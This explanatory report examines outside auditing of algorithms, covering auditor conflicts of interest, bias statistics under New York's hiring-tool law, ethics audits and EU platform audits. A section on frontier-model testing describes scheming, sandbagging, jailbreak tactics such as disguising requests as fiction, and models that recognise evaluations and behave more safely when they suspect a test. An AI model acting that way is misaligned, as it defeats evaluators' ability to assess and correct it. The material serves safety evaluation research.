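The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) was harsher, identifying "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorised representatives in its preliminary findings. Business Jet Traveler describes an example from the committee's final report. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The representative had apparently seen an important part of the danger. An outsider who knew the aircraft less well might have missed it, but would have had less reason to keep any concerns within the company.

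The inspector general's findings support the committee's final report, which might have a political slant because the Democratic majority staff wrote it. Besides delegation, the report blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. More staff at the regulator would not have helped if their managers ignored them. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, described the aircraft as "compliant and not safe", which criticizes the rules as well as the people who applied them.

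The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades, and flying has become much safer in that time, so one disaster doesn't show that delegation always fails. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for the work and banned supervisors from interfering with them. Boeing still pays its representatives.

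### Evidence from other industries

Raji and colleagues compare thirteen audit systems, nearly all of them American. In six, private third parties audit such things as organic farms, children's products and company accounts, and the audited company always chooses and pays the auditor. Public officials carry out the other four third-party schemes, such as nursing-home inspections, and the remaining three systems are first- or second-party audits. None of the thirteen uses the Gujarat arrangement, in which a neutral body selects and pays private auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that used it either, so their reform has little record outside their own experiment.

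There is plenty of evidence that choice and payment matter, though. In studies collected by Raji and colleagues, car owners tend to avoid emissions-testing stations that have failed their vehicles, and stations with more chances to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger R.

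The evidence on particular remedies is more mixed. One study found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge of a financial audit, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the two years afterwards. A new partner may notice things the previous one had stopped questioning, but also has to learn the business from the beginning. Another study found that auditors who hoped to sell other services wrote equally good expert reports on takeovers.

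The timing of inspections also seems to matter. Patients rated 205 English hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods, and unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about care than announced ones. Likewise, PIP's staff hid their gel before each audit.

Most of these studies used data from existing markets, so something other than payment may explain part of the differences. For instance, owners of badly maintained cars may seek out lenient stations. Raji and colleagues also call their selection of evidence incomplete and warn that one safeguard may work only alongside another. But similar results from such different industries make it unlikely that Gujarat's auditors were unusual in responding to whoever hired them. The size of their response may not hold elsewhere, because few places have auditing as corrupt as Gujarat's was.

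Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They add that a company can compromise an audit in other ways. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped frame the auditors' questions in a "cooperative audit". Paying the auditors from a neutral source would not have prevented that, because they could have answered every question in the audit honestly and still not asked the awkward ones.

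### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform depended on auditors and re-inspectors measuring the same chemicals at the same outlets with the same methods, so that a large and systematic gap between their readings was a sign of dishonesty. There is no agreed measure of fairness, so a gap between two evaluators of the job-screening program might only mean that they had measured different things. If a regulator paid bonuses for agreement, evaluators might just learn to use whichever measure the re-inspector preferred. Re-inspection would work only after somebody had settled which measure of fairness to use.

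Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable assessors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked in the first year, and more firms volunteered than the new system needed. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a vendor's data and software, and a vendor will worry about handing them to a firm that also works for a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would reduce that expense but give the auditor more time to grow close to the vendor.

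Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator punished the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants at least once. Without a similar threat, a vendor could receive an accurate report that its program is biased and leave it unchanged.

Chance discovery is also less likely with AI than with implants or aircraft. Ruptured implants and aircraft crashes led to investigations. Job applicants rejected by an AI system see no comparable sign of failure, so q may stay near zero unless somebody deliberately checks the assessor's work.

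That check should be easier for software than for smoke, which disperses before a second inspector can measure it. If the vendor has to keep the version that the assessor tested and the test data, a second evaluator can repeat the test on exactly the same program a year later. This would expose an invented result, but not a test that the first assessor chose to leave out.

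## How can an outside evaluator check bias, ethics and safety?

An evaluator with no conflict of interest still has to decide what to test and what the results show. Bias in hiring is the easiest case because evaluators can count how many applicants from each group are selected, although people disagree about which numbers matter. Ethics is harder to measure, so auditors mostly examine how a company makes its decisions. Safety tests of the most capable AI models can often show that a danger exists but can rarely rule one out.

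### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues propose the *criterion audit*, a method modeled on financial auditing. An independent auditor breaks a law or standard into conditions, gathers evidence on each, and gives an opinion on whether an AI system meets them all. The vendor makes claims about its system and supplies most of the evidence, as managers do with a company's accounts, but it doesn't write the conditions.

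Lam and colleagues developed audit criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools but doesn't require the tools to pass. The law requires at least a calculation of how a tool affects people of each sex and ethnic group. Lam and colleagues thought this too narrow, so they added criteria on who in the company is accountable for bias and how the company assesses the risks, for a total of 14. They work for BABL AI, a company that has performed these audits since 2022, so they know the practical problems first-hand but also have a commercial interest in the method.

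An audit of a job-screening program would start by defining what counts as part of the program. One component might turn a CV into a work history and another might score that history, while each employer sets the minimum score for an interview. All three affect who gets an interview, so an audit of the scoring component alone would miss the effects of the other two.

The vendor then runs its own bias test and submits the results with supporting documents. It must use recent data and explain why they are suitable. It must also say how it determined which applicants are women. If it guessed from first names, it has to justify this method and show how much wrong guesses could change the result. Finally, it must define what counts as selection, such as a score above the employer's cut-off, and disclose the settings it used. Otherwise, it could quietly run the test at a lenient cut-off that no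 employer chooses.

Other documents must show who is accountable for bias and whether that person or committee can change the product. If it is a committee, the vendor must also prove that it was doing its job before the audit began.

Findings in one part of an audit can affect how the auditor judges another. Suppose the auditor learns from the vendor's risk assessment that the program ranks candidates and that recruiters rarely look past the first page. Reaching the first page then matters more than passing the cut-off, so the auditor should question a bias test that measures only the cut-off.

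Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, perhaps by reading original messages or watching an engineer repeat the calculation. The auditor then publishes a report that states whether the program met each criterion and gives the overall outcome and a formal opinion.

This procedure checks the vendor's test and doesn't replace it. Lam and colleagues describe a direct version, in which auditors run the tests themselves, and think it may guard better against rubber-stamping. The indirect version saves work when a company has many systems and its own audit team. Its weakness is that an engineer who repeats the vendor's calculation can confirm the arithmetic, but not that the vendor handed over every application. Lam and colleagues also concede that AI auditing has no agreed set of outcomes like the four opinions used in financial auditing, and that little stops auditors from making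 their audits easy to pass.

### The impact ratio

The calculation at the centre of the audit is simple. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the program selects. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. Suppose the program selects 80 of 200 men and 28 of 100 women:

Men's selection rate: 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

Women's selection rate: 28 ÷ 100 = 28%

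Women's impact ratio: 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contains a rule of thumb for such figures, the *four-fifths rule*. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts one group at a disadvantage. One of Lam and colleagues' detailed criteria uses this rule and requires the vendor to explain any ratio below 0.8. The program would have had to select 32 women to reach that ratio.

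Now suppose the vendor tests only 75 applications, and the program selects 20 of 50 men and 7 of 25 women. The rates are again 40% and 28%, so the ratio is still 0.70. But this result is weak evidence, because selecting just one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80 and satisfied the rule.

A significance test puts a number on that weakness. It gives the probability that a program which favours neither sex would produce a gap at least this large by chance. In the larger sample, the program selected 108 of 300 people, or 36%, so the test statistic is

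z = (0.40 − 0.28) ÷ √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.04.

This means that the gap is about twice the size of a typical chance variation. The probability of a gap that large in either direction is about 4%, just under the conventional limit of 5%. With a quarter as many people, z halves to 1.02 and the probability rises to about 31%. (Lam and colleagues prescribe another calculation, Fisher's exact test, for samples under 30. If the auditor applies that limit to the 25 women, the probability is 44%.)

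Very large samples bring the opposite problem, as the last row of this table shows.

| Applications | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 0.70 | 31% |
| 300 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 | 4% |
| 15,000 | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 1,800 of 5,000 (36%) | 0.90 | About 2 in a million |

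With 15,000 applications, the program satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap, and 200 more women would have got through at the men's rate. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, showed that the rule can produce large errors in both directions. The regulations partly allow for this by letting agencies disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and act on a higher one if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. An auditor who reports the ratio without the sample size therefore leaves out evidence needed to interpret it.

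The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts still advise employers to analyse their hiring for adverse impact. An auditor can do the same arithmetic without the guidelines, but may soon need another authority for the 0.8 limit.

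The ratio is least informative about small minorities. Lam and colleagues let a vendor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, if it gives a reason and discloses the group's numbers. In a sample of 300, the vendor could leave out a group of five people. New York's law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

### When fairness measures conflict

A ratio of 0.70 doesn't prove that the program treats equally qualified men and women differently. Suppose 100 of the 200 men and 35 of the 100 women have the qualifications the job needs. The program selects 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex and nobody else, which gives 80 men and 28 women. A qualified woman has the same chance of selection as a qualified man, yet the impact ratio is 0.70.

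The vendor can't fix the ratio without creating another problem. To match the men's selection rate of 40%, the program would have to select 40 women, but only 35 are qualified. It could instead select only 56 men, but then a qualified man would have a 56% chance of being selected, compared with 80% for a qualified woman.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let q be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, t the share of qualified applicants whom the program selects, and f the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The group's selection rate is

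qt + (1 − q)f.

If t and f are the same for men and women, the gap between their selection rates is

(q for men − q for women) × (t − f).

In the example, that comes to (0.50 − 0.35) × (0.80 − 0) = 0.12, the whole gap of 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the two groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, and a program for which t equals f can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

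Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, mention a list of over 20 measures and describe some as mutually exclusive. That description is slightly too strong for the two measures above, which agree when men and women are equally qualified, though an auditor can't count on that being the case.

Evaluators can't use statistics to decide which measure is right. People who think employers should hire the best-qualified applicants will want to compare qualified men's and women's chances of being selected. This comparison needs a label for who is qualified, and the label may be biased. If past managers treated an unbroken career as a qualification, many mothers will be labeled unqualified, and the program will look fair while it repeats the managers' decisions. The impact ratio doesn't need this label, so it can expose the pattern, but it also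 flags differences that have an innocent cause.

Somebody has to choose the bias measure before the audit, because a vendor or auditor who chooses afterwards can calculate several and report whichever looks best. New York's legislators chose the impact ratio, whereas the EU AI Act leaves the choice open.

### Auditing ethics

An ethics-based audit covers more than bias. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) defines it as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's or system's behaviour is consistent with ethical principles set in advance. A principle such as "respect people's dignity" is hard to turn into something an auditor can check.

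ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) explains how auditors should apply the organisation's pass-or-fail criteria. The verb in each criterion determines how binding it is. A company must do whatever it "shall" do. It can decline to do what it "should" do if it records why it accepts the risk. Where it "may" do something, it only has to document its choice with the pros and cons. The auditor looks for proof in contracts, correspondence, logs and procedure manuals, and sometimes in technical tests.

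The vendor might have to decide whether the job-screening program should mark down people with gaps in employment, such as carers. The auditor would look for minutes of a debate, a fair summary of the arguments on each side, and evidence that the vendor carried out its decision. Two competent auditors would probably agree on whether these documents exist. But ForHumanity mostly doesn't prescribe what the vendor should decide. The vendor could debate the matter carefully, keep marking carers down and still pass the audit, unless another criterion or a law forbade the penalty.

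The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca tried a looser method. It published its own principles for ethical AI in November 2020 and commissioned an outside firm to audit how well it had put them into practice a year later. Mökander and Floridi followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. (AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research, a conflict that the two researchers disclose.)

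The auditors reviewed AstraZeneca's overall management of AI and looked closely at selected projects. Instead of working through a checklist, they asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, and followed up on the answers. They ran no technical tests, which puzzled some staff. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Even without these tests, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work.

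The audit of AstraZeneca revealed weaknesses that a test of a single program would probably have missed. Staff in some parts of the company hadn't heard of the document that explained the principles. The staff responsible for one system couldn't answer the auditors' questions about its training data, because an outside supplier held the data and wouldn't share them. AstraZeneca also had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the company to pick the projects they examined. This is a serious limitation, because a manager is unlikely to volunteer the worst project.

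Mökander and Floridi also saw benefits. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because the audit was coming, and some of the best moments were arguments between staff and auditors about how to measure a system's properties. But they didn't measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards. They conclude that a process audit can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not claims about what its systems will do to people over time. In a later thesis, Mökander similarly concludes that ethics-based auditing has significant limitations but can help organisations find and reduce some risks.

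Pass-or-fail criteria have much the same strengths and weaknesses as compliance checking, and open questions have much the same ones as open-ended evaluation. A sensible audit would probably use both criteria and open questions, with fixed criteria where the law is clear.

Neither approach shows that the values themselves are right. AstraZeneca's auditors measured the company against principles it had written for itself. ForHumanity takes its values from each country's laws and shared morals. It says it supports gender equality but would leave it out of its criteria where a state doesn't accept the principle. Where the government is elected, this respects its authority. But it also means that a job-screening program could earn an ethics certificate in one country while treating women in a way that would make it fail in another.

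### Testing advanced models for danger

The job-screening program can treat people unfairly, but the worry that AI could help a terrorist build a weapon concerns the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators have developed other methods for those models.

A *capability test* shows what a model could do at its most dangerous. Evaluators might ask it to break into a computer network built for the test, usually with its safeguards off and plenty of tools and attempts. A *safeguard test* measures how well the model's protections hold. Testers pose as malicious users and try to get forbidden help, perhaps by disguising a request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Evaluators can also review the vendor's *safety case*, a written argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

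A positive result in either kind of test is strong evidence. If the model breaks into the network even once, it can do so, and if a tester extracts instructions for making a nerve agent, the safeguards can fail. Sample size and the vendor's motives matter little then. A negative result is much harder to interpret, and vendors usually need negative results to argue that a model is safe.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the problem. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, the model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and understand its own situation. DeepMind tested these abilities and concluded that the model didn't have both.

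*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working mostly from published documents. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, several tests of stealth overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

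The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These incidents undermine DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. However, both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could plan something similar unnoticed.

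Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case by setting out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique meant to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had published it only as research, but they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They praised the safety case's clarity. Their review is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps in a written argument without using the model, but it isn't evidence that the model was dangerous.

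### Why passing a test proves so little

Some of the uncertainty is ordinary statistics. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. If the true success rate were r, the probability of this result would be

(1 − r)^1000,

which drops below 5% only when r is above about 0.3%. A success rate of 0.3% is therefore still compatible with the test, and at that rate a million similar attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. Even this figure assumes that real attackers resemble the testers. In practice, attackers can share whatever works, and they may have months instead of days.

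*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations of frontier AI have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. These evaluators have therefore had trouble judging the safeguards inside the companies.

Another difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each family of commercial models, the newest model tested did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer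 models that the study doesn't cover.

These figures probably overstate how much suspicion the models would show unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. The ratings also depended partly on which model had written the answers in the real conversations. The study measured whether models can spot a test but did not examine whether they behave differently when they do.

The evidence that AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes the most direct experiment, by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Since the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result suggests that awareness of being tested caused part of the good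 behaviour.

*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that instruct or control robots, gives similar evidence. On hazardous tasks, 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs were unsafe when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of its other runs. But the model may have suspected tests more often in scenarios that were easier to handle safely, and the researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model noted that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct answer might be to refuse, but then poured the hazardous liquid. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between noticing a test and changing behaviour, although it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one openly available model.

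An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because nobody knows how large the effect is for a given model. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests should help, and Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report each test's results together with how recognisable the test is. A safety test that the model almost always recognises has the same weakness as the announced visits to the PIP factory.

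Results also go out of date. Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for not stating how long its safety case would remain valid or what would invalidate it. The case relied on the model lacking situational awareness, and they pointed out that developers are actively working to increase this ability because it makes AI products more useful. A model can also become more dangerous without retraining if its users connect it to new tools.

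Auditors of ordinary AI systems have rules for when an assessment needs updating. ForHumanity's certificates last 12 months and must be updated if the system changes significantly. For New York's audits, Lam and colleagues want the vendor's bias analysis to be less than a year old, or to follow any major update.

The table applies these points to particular claims. "Firm" means that a second competent evaluator with the same access would very probably reach the same conclusion. "Limited" means that the evidence supports the claim but leaves serious doubt. These grades are judgements, not an official scale.

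| Claim | Assurance possible today | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program selected 80 of 200 men and 28 of 100 women in this sample | Firm | Anyone with the data can repeat the count |
| The vendor has a committee responsible for bias, and the committee does its work | Firm | Auditors can compare minutes, product changes and interviews |
| The program will select women at least four-fifths as often as men at a new employer | Limited | Applicants and settings differ between employers |
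| Qualified women and qualified men have the same chance | Limited | The answer depends on who decides what "qualified" means |
| The program is fair or ethical, with no measure specified | None | Evidence can't choose between values |
| A model can do a particular dangerous task | Firm, once it has done it | One success is enough |
| A model can't do a particular dangerous task | Limited | The tests may be too narrow, or the model may underperform |
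| Safeguards will stop determined attackers | Limited | Attackers may try methods that testers didn't |
| A model behaves as safely in use as it did in tests | None from tests alone | Models can often recognise a test |
| The next version will be as safe as this one | None | Nobody has tested it yet |

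## What happened when laws required outside audits of algorithms?

Two laws have required outside audits of algorithms for long enough to have a track record. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and it began to apply to the first companies in August 2023.

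### What New York's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

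The auditor calculates the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not prevent an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 from continuing to use the tool.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This comparison can miss large disparities among the top scorers. Suppose a job-screening program scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

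The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor, and the audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

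### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

Two employers could therefore use the same job-screening program, and only one would need an audit. The one that needs it interviews whoever scores highest, while the other gives the score a weight of 30%, a recruiter's reading of the CV 35% and a written test 35%. Each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit and doesn't have to file that judgement. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the decision.

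The city chose this wording deliberately. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues reviewed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry wanted.

### Why so few audits appeared

Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's point of view in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted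 an audit.

The study can't establish how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. Such an employer may have no automated tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, be unaware of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it posted somewhere obscure or kept private. Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

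The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, warehouses or restaurants. And since the students didn't submit applications, they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But published audits were similarly scarce in a longer search. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every published audit, and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of these companies use software to handle applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

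An employer that does fall under the law has a good reason to stay quiet. Publishing a low ratio is legal under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence of discrimination under federal law. Not publishing costs at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, which assumes the top fine every day, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. Some of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had clients who paid for an audit of a tool they knew the law covered, and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell study began. (Nobody knows why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.)

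The published ratios are consistent with some employers hiding poor results. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each, many for small groups, and a single low one can easily arise by chance. Still, the later figure shows that many employers published results that a lawyer might use against them, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation for the missing audits, and employers' ability to exempt themselves probably matters more.

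### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 firms up to November 2024. Even audits that followed the rules were often poor evidence about bias.

The commonest problem was that nobody knew who the applicants were. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for more people than not. The law requires the auditor to state how many such people there are and leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

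s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

Suppose the job-screening program selects 80 of 200 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 150, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.43. An audit that reports 0.90 therefore establishes rather little. In audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

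The rules allow audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the scores came from a random number generator, so those audits couldn't show how the tool treats people.

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's tools whose results seem to come partly from the same analyses. A reader of JetBlue's audit can't tell how much of it concerns JetBlue. Pooling saves money and gives the auditor a larger sample, but employers set their own cut-offs, and a tool that is harmless at one cut-off may be harmful at another.

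Companies still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One audit firm declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### How the auditors saw it

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One saw it as a first attempt that was bound to go wrong but had to be made before others could follow.

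The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law applies to employers because the city has no authority over software vendors based elsewhere, but the vendors often hold the records. Auditors said that some vendors refused to release data and that non-disclosure agreements made it harder to get. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, since half the American population is. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which Groves and colleagues say the city's rules forbid.

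The law specifies a precise formula, but auditors who did get the data had a great deal of freedom in choosing what to put into it. One said, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", and added that they never would. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the law lets an auditor exclude historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the report says so. The law also leaves open how the auditor gets access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

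The auditors also disagreed about what counts as an auditor. Some thought that advising a client on how to fix its tool was part of the job. Others thought it disqualified them, and two cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limits what financial auditors may sell their clients. Some companies had another of their own departments do early audits, on the theory that it counted as independent. The city's rules exclude anyone employed by the company, so those audits appear to have been clear violations.

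The auditors reported some good effects. One said the work left clients with a single document describing their AI system, which staff could then argue about. Wright and colleagues think the law does the most good by making employers measure what their tools do. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown that hiring in New York became fairer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that took part in the interview study, concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing.

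### One violation or seventeen?

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints, which is a weak method when applicants can't tell whether a tool is covered. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

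The department had also looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same audits, they found at least 17 possible violations. Both had the same public documents, so better access can't explain the difference. According to DLA Piper, the department had ignored its own enforcement workbook and hadn't consulted the city's technology office.

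An employer deciding in 2024 whether to get an audit could thus assume that its chance of being caught for skipping it was close to zero. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. Enforcement may increase, since the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The law firm WilmerHale, in a 2026 warning to clients titled *Don't Try This in New York City*, expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff.

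### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope. It requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes their names. A company that disputes its designation has to challenge it in court rather than exempt itself. Because the list is public, anyone can see which audit reports are missing.

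Each of these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, and take steps to reduce them. Once a year it must also pay an outside organisation to audit whether it has met all its duties under the Act. The audit covers far more than algorithms, including how the platform handles users' complaints and what it discloses about advertising.

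For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor may leave a duty without a conclusion if the report explains why it couldn't be audited. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fell short on one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that ignored many. Readers therefore need the conclusions on individual duties to judge how well a platform complied. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. It must later publish the audit and its response, minus confidential material.

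The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Meta's platforms, the consultancy FTI audited X, and the start-up Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI had also written a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The Commission can act without an auditor's verdict. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before any audit appeared, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. An audit can still supply evidence for a case like this, but the case shows that a regulator with its own powers of investigation can make substantial progress without one. New York's department has no such powers, according to Wright and colleagues.

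### Who gains from the audit market?

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, criticized the European scheme before its first reports came out, predicting that the large accounting firms would dominate auditing and turn it into a standard product with few awkward questions.

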